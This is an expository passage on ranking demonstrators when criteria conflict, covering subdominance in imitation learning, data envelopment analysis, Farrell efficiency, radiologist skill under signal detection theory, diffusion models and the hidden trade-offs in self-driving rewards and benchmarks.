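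To dominate all four drivers, an imitator would need to match or beat Fast's 20 minutes and Cautious's 1 near-miss. Suppose no one can finish in 20 minutes or less with fewer than 2 near-misses. An imitator with 20 minutes and 2 near-misses would then dominate Fast, and also a driver with 22 minutes and 3 near-misses, but no policy could dominate both Fast and Cautious. A fifth driver who took 17 minutes would lower the time requirement to 17. The further demonstrators spread out along the front, the fewer policies dominate them all, and eventually none does. If Fast and Cautious are on the front, no policy dominates either of them.

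Ziebart and colleagues foresee this, and it is why they minimise a shortfall rather than insist on dominance. But adding up shortfalls on different criteria requires a rate of exchange. Consider imitators that take between 20 and 25 minutes and have between 1 and 3 near-misses, again with slopes of 1 and no margin. They have no shortfall against Middling or Clumsy. An imitator with $t$ minutes and $n$ near-misses falls short of Fast by $t-20$ and of Cautious by $n-1$, so the total is

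$$(t-20)+(n-1)=t+n-21$$

Apart from the constant, this is the drivers' cost at a price of 1. Whoever minimises it has accepted that price, perhaps without noticing.

The choice of units determines how much a near-miss counts relative to a minute. The imitator with 22 minutes and 2 near-misses per 100 trips has a total shortfall of 3, which beats the 3.5 of a rival with 23 minutes and 1.5 near-misses. If the engineer counts near-misses per 1,000 trips instead, the totals for the same driving become 12 and 8, and the rival wins.

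Ziebart and colleagues also define a relative version, which divides each shortfall by the demonstrator's own figure. They used it in their experiment because the absolute version gave long cursor movements too much influence over the learned weights. Percentages have no units, but adding them still implies a trade-off between time and near-misses. The imitator is 10% slower than Fast and has 100% more near-misses than Cautious. The total is now $t/20+n-2$, which counts one near-miss as much as 20 minutes. The relative version is also undefined if a demonstrator has no near-misses, as will happen on most single trips. In both versions, the trade-off depends on the mix of demonstrators. With three drivers like Fast and one like Cautious, the absolute version would count a near-miss as much as a third of a minute, down from one minute, because each lost minute would count three times.

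In practice the algorithm learns the slopes from the data, which largely removes the effect of units. The result still depends on how the demonstrations are distributed, rather than on anyone's view of how bad a near-miss is. One of the theorems shows that, with no margin, the summed subdominance equals the largest amount by which any assessor could rate the imitator worse than the demonstrator, if the weight on each criterion $k$ must lie between 0 and the slope $\alpha_k$.

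*Superhuman Fairness* (Memarrast, Vu and Ziebart, 2023) applied the approach to decisions about people, where accuracy competes with several definitions of fairness. Its experiments used census records to predict income and criminal records to predict reoffending. To beat a set of reference decisions, the classifier had to do better on the error rate and on three kinds of disparity between groups, all at once. Out of 50 sets, it beat 96% on the income data and 100% on the reoffending data. With noise added to the reference decisions, it beat 100% and 98%. The best of five existing methods beat 42% and 100% without noise, and 86% and 88% with it.

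These reference decisions came from an algorithm rather than from people. For each dataset, the team ran one existing fairness algorithm on random portions of the data, so the 50 sets of decisions differed mostly by chance and hardly at all in the trade-off behind them. This makes it much easier to beat them all at once than it would be to beat both Fast and Cautious. Memarrast and colleagues mention that human decisions may often fail to dominate one another. They also accept that if someone can state the right trade-off, a classifier optimised for it should do better than theirs.

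A later version, *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing* (Shah, Agadakos and colleagues, 2025), drops the assumption that demonstrators try to do as well as possible. It starts from Herbert Simon's theory that people facing hard decisions often settle for something acceptable. A novice at a lunar landing game, for example, may be content to land without crashing, however slowly. Each demonstrator has a personal cost function and a threshold that the cost must stay below, and the learner knows neither. A demonstrator who found their own demonstration acceptable must also accept an imitator that dominates it. The method trains a policy directly to reduce subdominance, without first inferring a cost function.

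Shah and colleagues tested the imitation method in five simulated environments: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft, and making three kinds of robot run or hop. An imperfect controller supplied 100 demonstrations for each. They divided how often the imitator dominated a demonstration by how often one randomly chosen demonstration dominated another. A ratio above 1 means the imitator did better than a typical demonstrator at satisfying the other demonstrators.

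| Environment | Main (online) version | Behavioural cloning | GAIL | T-REX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole | 2.64 | 0.19 | 2.24 | 0.04 |
| Lunar lander | 1.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Hopper | 1.63 | 0.00 | 6.40 | 0.00 |
| Half-cheetah | 1.93 | 0.00 | 3.99 | 0.00 |
| Walker | 1.44 | 8.73 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

GAIL trains a policy until a classifier can hardly distinguish it from the demonstrators, and T-REX infers a single reward from ranked demonstrations. The new method had the highest ratio in only two of the five environments, but it was the only one of the four methods to stay above 1 in all of them. The ratios don't measure how often the imitator dominated anyone. If demonstrations rarely dominate each other, an imitator that dominates them twice as often still does so rarely.

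A single score can hide worse performance on one criterion. On the cart and pole, T-REX earned a return of 199, compared with an average of 116 for the demonstrations, and kept the pole almost perfectly upright. But it moved the cart sideways far more than the demonstrators had, so it dominated almost none of them.

Given recordings of non-experts playing the lunar landing game, the new method's main version averaged 193 points, compared with the players' 173, and all five rival methods scored below zero. Four other variants of the new method scored lower than the players, from 6 down to −487, so the method is sensitive to how it is implemented.

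The guarantee assumes that the learner knows every criterion the demonstrators care about. An imitator could dominate Fast on minutes and near-misses and still make its passengers sick. One variant learns three criteria of its own from demonstrations labelled acceptable or unacceptable. Its ratios on the original criteria ranged from 1.46 to 2.24, which is encouraging, but the same variant scored −487 on the human recordings. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that the formal guarantee may not hold when the criteria are unknown. Someone also has to supply the labels, and a person who labels Fast's driving unacceptable has already weighed speed against safety.

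### The most favourable price

Another way to avoid choosing how to weight the criteria, long used in operations research, is to let each candidate choose their own weights. Charnes, Cooper and Rhodes (1978) introduced this technique, later known as data envelopment analysis, in *Measuring the efficiency of decision making units*. They wanted to compare public bodies such as schools, whose results have no market price. Their example is an education programme whose results included arithmetic scores, attitudes towards the community, and the ability to tread water and turn over in a swimming pool.

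Each school's score is the weighted sum of its outputs divided by the weighted sum of its inputs, under whichever non-negative weights suit it best. The one restriction is that no school in the comparison may exceed 1 under those weights. For drivers, a completed trip can serve as the output, and minutes and near-misses as the inputs. The score of driver $i$ is then the best available cost divided by the driver's own cost, at the price that makes this ratio largest:

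$$\text{score}_i=\max_{p\ge 0}\ \frac{\min_j\,(t_j+p\,n_j)}{t_i+p\,n_i}$$

Fast and Cautious both score 1, since each has the lowest cost on her own side of the price of 2. Middling and Clumsy both do best at a price of 2, where the lowest cost is 28. Middling's cost there is 31, so she scores $28/31$, or 0.90. Clumsy's is 37, so she scores $28/37$, or 0.76. Middling's score means that if Fast drove about 57% of the trips and Cautious the rest, the pair would need only 90% of Middling's minutes and have 90% of her near-misses. Charnes and colleagues compare inefficient units with mixtures of efficient ones in the same way.

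The score separates poor drivers from good ones and, unlike dominance, measures the gap between them. It also doesn't depend on units, as Beasley points out in the teaching notes *Data envelopment analysis*, because the trade-off rate adjusts to any change of scale. But Fast and Cautious get the same score, which means only that each ranks first under some trade-off.

Letting drivers choose their own weights can also make their scores too high. A driver with 20 minutes and 6 near-misses would score 1 by giving near-misses a weight of zero, although Fast dominates her. Charnes and colleagues deal with this by withholding the label "efficient" from any unit that could improve on one criterion without getting worse on another. That doesn't help with Reckless, who has 25 minutes and 60 near-misses. She would also choose a weight of zero and score $20/25$, or 0.80, which puts her above Clumsy,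 who has only 5 near-misses.

One remedy is to limit the weights that drivers may choose. With weights from 1 to 3, Reckless's score falls to 0.28 and Clumsy's stays at 0.76. Beasley calls such limits value judgements and gives an example with bank branches. One branch scores 43% when there are no limits on how business and personal transactions are weighted, and 41% once management decides that a business transaction is worth at least twelve personal ones.

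*Ranking Intervals and Dominance Relations for Ratio-Based Efficiency Analysis* develops a way to find the best and worst rank each candidate can reach across a range of permitted weights. If any weights are allowed, Fast and Cautious can each come anywhere from first to third, Middling comes second or third, and Clumsy is always fourth. These ranges describe the dispute better than scores of 1 for both Fast and Cautious.

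Analysts applied the method to the twelve departments of a technical university. Members of the resource committee assigned points to 44 kinds of output, from degrees to publications, and the analysis allowed any mixture of their opinions. Three departments had the top score of 1. One of them could rank as low as seventh under some permitted weights, while another never ranked below third. Three other departments took the bottom three places under all permitted weights. Some people worried that members had chosen weights to favor their own departments, so the analysts capped each member's influence at half the total, and the results hardly changed.

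The top drivers stay tied as long as the permitted range of trade-off rates includes 2. Under the dispatcher's range of 3 to 7.2, Cautious still scores 1, but Fast drops to 0.91.

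## Ability distinguished from the choice of trade-off

Every comparison so far has been between results, such as minutes per trip and near-misses. But skill often means what a person is able to do, and a driver's results also depend on what she wants. Fast may be able to drive like Cautious, with 26 minutes and 1 near-miss, but prefer not to. If Cautious could also match Fast's figures, the two would have the same options and differ only in which one they chose. We could then call them equally skilled without deciding how many minutes avoiding a near-miss is worth.

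Someone who argues this way can concede that Fast's and Cautious's results have no order until somebody decides how to weigh the criteria against each other, but claims that results are the wrong thing to rank. On this view, skill is the range of results a person could reach, and preference determines which of those results they choose. One driver is more skilled than another if, for every result the other could reach, she could reach one at least as good on every criterion. This objection is better than the earlier ones because it explains why two people can drive so differently without either being the worse driver.

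### Farrell's two efficiencies

Economists have used a version of this distinction since Michael Farrell's *The Measurement of Productive Efficiency* (1957), which set out to compare firms. A firm can use more labour and machinery than its output requires, or it can use them in the wrong proportions, given what each costs. Farrell's technical efficiency measures how well a firm avoids using too much of everything. His price efficiency, which economists now usually call allocative efficiency, measures how well it chooses the proportions. Førsund and Sarafoglou (2003), in *The Tale of Two Research Communities*, define both as ratios whose product is the firm's overall efficiency:

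$$\underbrace{\frac{\text{lowest possible cost}}{\text{actual cost}}}_{\text{overall}}=\underbrace{\frac{\text{cost without waste}}{\text{actual cost}}}_{\text{technical}}\times\underbrace{\frac{\text{lowest possible cost}}{\text{cost without waste}}}_{\text{price}}$$

"Without waste" means that the firm shrinks all its inputs in the same proportion until it reaches the best-practice frontier. If minutes and near-misses are the inputs, the drivers' technical efficiencies are their scores from data envelopment analysis, such as 0.90 for Middling. At a price of 3, Middling's cost without waste would be 30.7, while Cautious's cost is 29. Middling's price efficiency is therefore 0.94, and her overall efficiency is 0.85.

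| Driver | Technical efficiency | Overall, at price 1 | at 3 | at 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Cautious | 1.00 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Middling | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Clumsy | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.56 |

Technical efficiency can be measured without deciding how many minutes a near-miss counts for, and Fast and Cautious score equally on it. But an engineer can't use it to choose whom to copy. Although Middling is less efficient than Fast, Middling is slightly better overall if a near-miss counts for six minutes, because Fast has one more near-miss and Middling takes only five minutes longer.

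Farrell's firms also had an advantage over drivers, because inputs such as fertiliser have market prices and near-misses don't. *The Frontier Production Function* (King, 1980) offers analysts a choice between the market prices of inputs and the prices that each firm actually pays.

Technical efficiency is only a rough measure of ability. Farrell's benchmark was the best practice among the firms he observed, so adding a faster and safer fifth driver would lower the other four drivers' scores without making them less able. The score also depends on how one measures the distance to the frontier. In a numerical example from Aparicio (2013), different methods split the same overall inefficiency into quite different technical and allocative parts. A technical efficiency of 1 also describes only how Fast drives now, so it doesn't show how well she would do if asked to be careful.

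### Telling the sick from the healthy

Ability is easier to see in diagnosis, because a patient either has the disease or doesn't. Suppose three radiologists, Strict, Lenient and Hazy, each read chest X-rays from 1,000 patients, 200 of whom have pneumonia. A radiologist's true positive rate is the share of sick patients she diagnoses with pneumonia, and her false positive rate is the share of healthy patients she diagnoses with it.

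| Reader | True positive rate | False positive rate | Missed cases | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 0.69 | 0.16 | 62 | 128 |
| Lenient | 0.84 | 0.31 | 32 | 248 |
| Hazy | 0.69 | 0.31 | 62 | 248 |

Strict and Lenient are in the same position as Fast and Cautious. Lenient misses 30 fewer cases than Strict but raises 120 more false alarms. Her results are better if a miss is more than four times as bad as a false alarm, and Strict's are better if it is less than four times as bad.

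Signal detection theory, which grew out of work on radar, shows how these two could have the same ability. In its simplest version, the equal-variance normal model, each X-ray leaves the reader with an impression of how strongly it suggests pneumonia. Impressions of healthy patients follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Impressions of sick patients follow the same distribution, moved up by a distance $d'$. The reader diagnoses pneumonia when the impression exceeds a threshold $c$. If $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $x$, the true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR) are

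$$\text{TPR}=\Phi(d'-c),\qquad \text{FPR}=\Phi(-c),$$

$$\text{so that}\quad d'=\Phi^{-1}(\text{TPR})-\Phi^{-1}(\text{FPR}).$$

The distance $d'$ is the reader's sensitivity, meaning how well she can tell sick patients from healthy ones. (Doctors often use "sensitivity" to mean the true positive rate, which is different.) The formula gives $0.50+0.99$ for Strict and $0.99+0.50$ for Lenient, so both have a sensitivity of about 1.5. Hazy's is $0.50+0.50$, or about 1.0.

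A reader with a given sensitivity can reach many pairs of rates by moving her threshold. With a very high threshold she diagnoses nobody, and both rates are 0. As she lowers it, both rates rise, until she diagnoses everybody and both are 1. These pairs form her receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Strict and Lenient are on the same curve, and Strict would have Lenient's rates if she lowered her threshold from 0.99 to 0.50. Hazy is on a lower curve. She catches no more cases than Strict and raises no fewer false alarms than Lenient. If she raised her threshold until she had as few false alarms as Strict, she would catch only half of the sick patients.

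The objection works well here, because we can say that Strict and Lenient are equally skilled, and Hazy less skilled than both, without deciding how bad a miss is. But a hospital that wants to train a machine on one reader's decisions still has to decide that. Cloning reproduces only the trade-off the reader chose, not the others open to her, so a machine that copied Strict perfectly would miss 62 cases, and one that copied Lenient perfectly would miss 32.

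*Observable Classification Patterns and Diagnostic Uncertainty in Parotid Ultrasound* (Pillong, Walzer and colleagues, 2026) separated sensitivity from threshold for six examiners. They each rated ultrasound images of the same 149 salivary gland lumps without seeing each other's answers, and tissue analysis had established which lumps were malignant. The examiners differed in sensitivity, and the most sensitive was a specialist with six years' experience of head and neck ultrasound, ahead of two colleagues with about twenty. Years of experience would therefore have been a poor substitute for measuring sensitivity.

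In four cases, all the examiners gave the same wrong answer. If the team had treated the majority opinion as the truth, as one might when there is no tissue sample, it would have marked all of those answers correct.

### Radiologists who diagnose more and miss more

Pillong and colleagues used a controlled comparison. Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2021), in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, also tried to separate ability from the choice of trade-off, but with records of ordinary hospital work. They used about 4.7 million chest X-rays that 3,199 radiologists read for emergency departments run by the US Veterans Health Administration between 1999 and 2015.

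In ordinary work, some doctors may get sicker patients than others. These departments, however, usually send an X-ray to whichever radiologist is on call, so among patients who arrive at the same place at a similar time, chance largely decides who reads whose X-ray. Chan and colleagues call this quasi-random assignment. They checked it by testing whether 77 characteristics of patients and X-ray orders predicted which kind of radiologist a patient got. The characteristics predicted a patient's diagnosis far better than they predicted the kind of radiologist. Some imbalance remained in the full sample, so the team repeated its main analysis at the 44 sites, out of 104, where patients' ages were evenly spread across radiologists, and the central result was stronger there.

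The records also show only one of the two kinds of error. Once a patient has taken antibiotics, it is often impossible to tell whether they had pneumonia, so researchers can't count false alarms directly. Misses show up because untreated patients get worse. The team counted a miss when a radiologist's patient left without a diagnosis of pneumonia and then received one within ten days.

These two observable figures, the share of patients diagnosed and the share missed, are enough to test whether two radiologists with similar patients have the same ROC curve. If they do, each additional diagnosis by the one who diagnoses more patients either catches a case or adds a false alarm. She can't miss more cases than her colleague, and her misses can't fall by more than the number of additional diagnoses.

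In the data, radiologists who diagnosed more patients with pneumonia also missed more cases. Moving a patient from a radiologist at the 10th percentile of diagnosis rates to one at the 90th would raise the chance of a diagnosis from 8.9% to 12.3% and, on average, also raise the chance of going home with untreated pneumonia. Differences in caution alone would produce the opposite pattern, so the radiologists must differ in ability.

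Caution gives less able radiologists a reason to diagnose more patients. Two radiologists who regard a miss as 6.71 times as bad as a false alarm, the average that Chan and colleagues estimate, should both diagnose pneumonia whenever its probability exceeds $1/(1+6.71)$, or about 13%. Under the study's model, in which 5.1% of patients at risk have the disease, a radiologist at the 90th percentile of accuracy would diagnose about 9.5% of them and miss pneumonia in about 0.5%. One at the 10th percentile would diagnose about 12% and still miss it in about 1.5%. The less accurate radiologist can seldom rule pneumonia out, so more healthy patients stay above the 13% threshold, while more sick patients fall below it. In *Missed diagnoses*, an article from SIEPR, his institute at Stanford, Gentzkow said that some doctors diagnose many patients because "they just aren't sure".

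The test shows that abilities differ, but not by how much. To estimate that, Chan and colleagues built a structural model, a mathematical account of how radiologists decide, with unknown quantities that can be estimated from data. In the model, each patient has an underlying degree of illness, and the radiologist receives a signal correlated with it. The stronger the correlation, the more skilled the radiologist. The model assumes that illness and signal are jointly normal, which fixes the shape of every possible ROC curve and ensures that no two cross. A radiologist's diagnosis and miss rates then identify a point on one curve. The curve gives their skill, and its slope at that point gives their preference, meaning how many false alarms they accept to avoid a miss.

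The estimated correlation averaged 0.85, ranging from 0.76 at the 10th percentile of radiologists to 0.93 at the 90th. The weight radiologists put on a miss relative to a false alarm ranged from 5.60 to 7.91. In the team's simulations, giving everyone average skill but leaving their preferences unchanged reduced variation in diagnosis rates by 39% and in miss rates by 78%. Giving everyone average preferences but leaving their skill unchanged reduced variation in diagnosis rates by 29% and hardly changed variation in miss rates. Microeconomic Insights' *The role of diagnostic skill*, a summary of the version published in 2022, has the same figures. An early draft by Chan and colleagues had 44% instead of 39%, so the exact share depends somewhat on the model, but their main findings held under many changes of sample and method.

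Mistaking differences in skill for differences in preference can do harm. A manager who thinks radiologists differ only in caution might tell them all to use the same threshold. In the team's simulations, even the best single threshold made patients worse off on balance, because it stopped less accurate radiologists from compensating for their uncertainty. Pairing radiologists at random and pooling what they saw closed about a third of the gap between current practice and perfect diagnosis, on the generous assumption that the two make independent mistakes.

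The labels "skill" and "preference" cover more than those words usually mean. A radiologist who overestimates their own accuracy will choose the wrong threshold, and the model records this as an unusual preference. Its measure of skill includes effort, help from colleagues, and how clearly the radiologist explains the findings to the doctor in charge. These distinctions don't affect the estimates, but they matter to anyone who infers a radiologist's values from their threshold.

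### Better for every purpose

Chan and colleagues could rank radiologists without first deciding how bad a miss is because they based their definition of skill on an idea the statistician David Blackwell published in 1953. A utility function assigns a value to each combination of a decision and the patient's true condition, such as treating a healthy patient. One radiologist is at least as skilled as another if she would do at least as well on average under every utility function when both make the best use of what they see.

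Blackwell proved that this holds exactly when the more skilled radiologist could reproduce the other's information by adding random noise to her own, a condition that doesn't involve utility. Strict could reproduce Hazy's information by blurring her own X-rays, but Hazy can't recover the detail missing from hers. In terms of ROC curves, the more skilled radiologist's is nowhere below the other's.

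This is Pareto dominance again, applied to everything a person could do rather than to what they did. It still can't rank every pair of people, because two curves can cross. Suppose that Rita flags 60% of pneumonia cases with 5% false positives, and can't tell the remaining X-rays apart. Sam flags 95% of cases with 40% false positives, and can't tell the X-rays he flags apart. Among the same 1,000 patients, 200 of whom have pneumonia, Rita misses 80 cases and raises 40 false alarms, while Sam misses 10 and raises 320. Each could also treat everybody or nobody, but neither has any other useful option. Rita does better if a miss is twice as bad as a false alarm, and Sam does better if it is six times as bad. Rita and Sam differ in ability, not just in preference, and nobody can rank their abilities without choosing a trade-off.

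Ability can also have several parts. Currie and Macleod (2017), in *Diagnosing Expertise*, distinguish how well doctors choose patients for an intensive procedure from how well they perform it, and a doctor may be good at one but poor at the other. In their model, doctors with better procedural skill use intensive procedures more on all their patients. An observer who looked only at how often a doctor uses these procedures could easily mistake skill for a preference for them.

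The objection therefore changes the argument about skill but doesn't overturn it. One kind of ranking needs no chosen trade-off, but it holds for every objective in some class, so it still depends on the class. Blackwell's definition, as Chan and colleagues use it, covers every utility function that depends only on the decision and on whether the patient has pneumonia. It doesn't cover the utility function of a hospital that also cares about how long each reading takes, or whether the radiologist notices a tumour on the same X-ray.

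In the study, more skilled radiologists spent longer on their reports. If some of them are more accurate because they take longer, the model's estimate of their ability partly reflects a choice to trade speed for accuracy. Adding reading time as a third criterion could make it impossible to rank a faster radiologist against a more accurate one, even when their ROC curves don't cross.

### Speed and caution in quick decisions

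Psychologists have a model for this trade-off between speed and accuracy. Roger Ratcliff introduced the diffusion model in *A Theory of Memory Retrieval* (1978) for quick choices between two answers, such as whether a word was on a list. The person collects noisy evidence until the running total reaches one of two boundaries, and then gives the corresponding answer. The drift rate $v$ is the average speed at which evidence builds up towards the correct answer, and it represents the quality of the evidence. The distance $a$ between the boundaries represents caution, since a cautious person demands more evidence before answering. If the total starts halfway between the boundaries and the noise has a variance of 1 per second, then

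$$P(\text{correct})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-av}},$$

$$\text{mean decision time}=\frac{a}{2v}\tanh\!\left(\frac{av}{2}\right).$$

Three imaginary people show how the model separates caution from ability.

| Person | Drift rate $v$ | Boundary distance $a$ | Correct answers | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hasty | 1 | 1 | 73% | 0.23 s |
| Steady | 1 | 2 | 88% | 0.76 s |
| Slow | 0.5 | 2 | 73% | 0.92 s |

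Hasty and Steady get evidence of the same quality, and Hasty could match Steady by waiting for more of it. Slow is as cautious as Steady but gets poorer evidence, and ends up both slower and less accurate. Slow also takes four times as long as Hasty and is no more accurate.

This separation can change the explanation for a difference in performance. *The Effects of Aging on Reaction Time in a Signal Detection Task* (Ratcliff, Thapar and McKoon, 2001) compared young adults with people over 60, who answered more slowly. In the fitted diffusion model, the older people were slower because they set more cautious boundaries and took about 50 milliseconds longer on steps outside the decision itself, such as pressing the key, not because they processed the information less well.

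Other results suggest that caution and drift rate aren't fully independent. Rae, Heathcote and colleagues (2014), in *The Hare and the Tortoise*, told people to stress either speed or accuracy while they judged brightness. People who hurried were less cautious, but they also collected poorer evidence, which lowered their drift rate. Driving may well be similar, since a driver in a hurry probably notices less. If so, someone who assumed that hurrying changes only caution would underestimate how well the driver can see when she takes her time.

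### What a few drives can show

All of these methods rely on data about outcomes, from tissue samples, return visits or the answer key of an experiment, which a set of driving demonstrations usually lacks. A recording of a drive includes its duration, but near-misses are rare, and even Fast would complete ten trips without a near-miss about two-thirds of the time.

Ranking demonstrators by skill also requires comparable cases. In *On Measuring Technical Efficiency*, Timmer (1970) measured the efficiency of American farming and repeated a warning by Hall and Winsten that judgements about managers are useless unless one understands the constraints each of them faces. He therefore measured each state's land by value rather than acreage, so that poor soil wouldn't be mistaken for poor farming. Similarly, drivers who record their own commutes choose their own roads and hours, so the driver with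 the most near-misses may have the most dangerous junction on their route rather than the least skill.

The shape of the frontier is the hardest thing to supply. Chan and colleagues could infer a whole ROC curve from one point because they assumed that signals were normally distributed. Nobody has a comparable formula for how many near-misses a given driver would avoid by taking six minutes longer, so a single point shows very little about the rest of a person's range. Suppose Fast has always driven in 20 minutes with 4 near-misses, and Cautious in 26 minutes with 1. The table assumes that these two styles are the only ones open to each driver, and gives four possibilities for what would happen if each tried to match the other's near-misses.

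| Fast, driving carefully (1 near-miss) | Cautious, in a hurry (4 near-misses) | More able driver |
|---|---|---|
| 26 minutes | 20 minutes | Equal |
| 25 minutes | 22 minutes | Fast |
| 28 minutes | 19 minutes | Cautious |
| 28 minutes | 22 minutes | Neither, because their ranges cross |

The existing recordings would look the same in all four cases. Even Clumsy, whom the other three dominate, could be an excellent driver who was enjoying the scenery. Dominance shows that his driving was worse, which is enough reason not to copy it, but it doesn't show whether he could drive better.

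Chan and colleagues note in a footnote that one could find more points on the same person's curve by changing the costs they face while their skill stays fixed. This is easier for an engineer collecting demonstrations than for an economist working from old hospital records. The engineer can ask each driver to drive the same route as if late for a train, and then as if a baby were asleep in the back. This would show which of the four cases is closest to the truth, if the drivers follow the instructions and make enough trips to produce a countable number of near-misses. It is realistic to ask this of drivers in a simulator, where they can easily make hundreds of trips and nobody gets hurt.

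## Whose trade-off a score of skill uses

Asking Fast and Cautious to drive in several styles could show what each can do. But the machine that learns from them must still drive in a particular style, and anyone who scores the recordings with a single number must still weigh minutes against near-misses. That trade-off could come from the demonstrator, the person who will use the machine, whoever writes the score, or the public, through laws and other shared rules.

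### Judged by one's own aim

It seems unfair to mark people down for failing at something they never attempted. A driving instructor avoids this by asking pupils what they were trying to do. If Fast says she was trying to be careful, her 4 near-misses per 100 trips count against her, but they may not if she was late for a train every morning.

Without such an answer, the scorer has to infer the aim from the driving, and then almost anyone comes out perfect. Take a driver $D$ who always does the same thing in the same situation, and write a reward that gives one point for each action $D$ would take and nothing for any other:

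$$r_D(s,a)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } a=\pi_D(s)\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

$D$ earns one point at every step, which is the most any policy can earn. So even Clumsy is flawless if his aim can be to drive exactly as he does.

The obvious remedy is to limit the aims that count, but whoever chooses those aims then decides which drivers can fall short. If only weighted sums of minutes and near-misses count, Fast and Cautious are still perfect, but Middling and Clumsy are not, because no weighting ranks either of them first. If meeting the delivery firm's limits of 25 minutes and 3 near-misses also counts as an aim, Middling becomes perfect too.

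Even when each driver's aim is known, their shortfalls are hard to compare. Suppose Middling counts a near-miss as 1 minute, and Fast, who wants to be careful but isn't, counts it as 5. By Middling's count, her total is 28 minutes a trip and the best of the four drivers' is 24, so she falls short by 4. By Fast's count, Fast's total is 40 and the best is 31, a shortfall of 9. Middling seems closer to her own ideal. But if each shortfall is converted to near-misses at the driver's own rate, Middling's is 4 and Fast's is only 1.8, so Fast seems closer.

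Neither calculation is wrong. Multiplying all of a person's scores by the same positive number changes none of their choices, so their aims don't determine the size of the unit. Percentages remove the unit but depend on where the count starts. For example, including a ten-minute walk to the car would bring everyone's cost closer to the best cost in percentage terms, but by different amounts. A person's own aim is a good basis for telling them how to improve, but not for ranking several people.

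### Users, scorers and the public

If the ranking is meant to decide whom a machine should copy, the machine's future user has a better claim to set the trade-off, since the user will live with the result. A courier firm and a school could reasonably choose different drivers from the same recordings. This is a reason to rank demonstrators when someone builds a machine, rather than store a permanent quality label with the data.

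How a car drives also affects people other than its user. Fast driving saves a passenger time, but it also causes near-misses with cyclists, who save no time. Knox and colleagues list taxi companies, manufacturers, regulators, pedestrians and nearby residents among those with a stake in how a car drives. They found no research on how to measure whether a reward fits these people's interests.

Asking people to choose between examples can rule out some priorities without settling which criterion matters most. *Safety-Oriented Trajectory Ranking from BEV Perception Outputs* (2026) compared several ranking rules with 146 votes in which people chose between two possible paths for a car, seen from above. Each rule put three criteria in order of priority and used the lower ones only to break ties. Agreement with the votes was lowest, at 45.2%, for a rule that put path length first. It was highest,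 at 84.9%, both for a rule that put an overall path score first and for one that put the distance left to the target first, so the votes did not settle which of these two criteria matters more.

Public rules can protect the cyclist, but they mostly set minimum standards, so two drivers who both obey the law can still differ a great deal. Some engineers try to get more guidance from the rules by ranking them by priority. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) compares a driving program with a human expert in 150 scenarios. With equal weights on all the rules, the program trails the human by 1.04 percentage points. Giving higher-priority rules more weight reduces the gap to 0.52 points, and making that weighting steeper reduces it to 0.41. People who agree on the order of the rules therefore still have to decide how much more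 the higher ones count.

The person who writes the scoring formula has the weakest claim to set the trade-off, because they usually bear neither the delay nor the danger. A fixed formula is still useful because it lets many teams compare results. Its weights should reflect what users want, within limits the public accepts, but in practice they have often been based on something else.

### Rewards that favoured a crash over staying parked

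In 2021, Knox and colleagues devised a test that turns the trade-off hidden in a driving reward into a number people can judge. They examined 19 papers that used reinforcement learning for self-driving, and could do the calculation for nine of the rewards. The test compares three trips: the car stays parked, drives well until it crashes halfway, or arrives safely. Almost everyone would rather leave a car parked than send it out to a certain crash, but the crash scored higher under seven of the nine rewards. This can happen when the points for covering half the route outweigh the penalty for crashing.

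For a reward that gets this comparison right, the next step is to find its indifference point. This is the probability $p$ of arriving safely at which setting out and staying parked have the same expected score:

$$G(\text{parked})=p\,G(\text{arrive})+(1-p)\,G(\text{crash})$$

Suppose a reward gives 0 for staying parked, 10 for arriving and −90 for crashing. Then $p$ is 0.9, or nine safe trips for every crash. On a 10-kilometre route, the nine safe trips cover 90 kilometres and the failed one covers 5 if the car crashes halfway, so driving earns more reward on average than staying parked as long as the car crashes less than once every 95 kilometres. A crash every 95 kilometres is clearly far too many, which is easier to judge than whether −90 is a suitable penalty.

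None of the nine rewards required safer driving than that of a drunk American aged 16 or 17. The team estimated the drunk teenager's crash rate by multiplying the rate for that age group by 37. Under the strictest reward, driving would have scored higher than parking even for a car that crashed about 2,000 times as often as the teenager. The rewards come from papers published by 2021, one of them about a racing video game, and they don't show how developers design rewards today.

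Such leniency was practical, because a program that can barely drive will learn to stay parked, and never improve, if the penalty for crashing is too large. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving gets better. But all eight teams that described their methods adjusted their rewards by trial and error until the learned driving seemed satisfactory. They chose numbers that made training work, and those numbers need not reflect how bad a crash is. Most of these rewards would rank a human driver who crashed halfway through a drive in a snowstorm above one who stayed at home.

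### The weights in current driving benchmarks

The benchmarks that researchers now use are much stricter about crashes. Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues (2024), in *Towards learning-based planning*, describe nuPlan, which tests planners, the programs that choose a car's path, in simulations based on recorded traffic. A serious failure, such as leaving the road, reduces the score for a scenario to zero. Otherwise, the score depends on a weighted average of four criteria:

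- time to collision, meaning how soon the car would hit something if it kept its speed and direction (weight 5)
- progress along the route (5)
- obeying the speed limit (4)
- comfort (2)

*CaRL* (2025) points out that a car that doesn't drive at all gets top marks on everything except progress. That would give it 11 points out of 16. nuPlan avoids this by giving a score of zero to any car that makes too little progress.

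Under the test that Knox and colleagues devised, driving has a higher expected nuPlan score than staying parked unless a serious crash is certain, because staying parked and having a serious crash both score zero. nuPlan isn't meant to define acceptable risk, and most of its scenarios require the car to move. But a developer who used the score alone to decide whether a car should set out would make a terrible decision.

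A later benchmark, which *NAVSIM* (2024) introduced, scores four seconds of planned driving at a time:

$$\text{score}=N\,D\times\frac{5P+5T+2C}{12}$$

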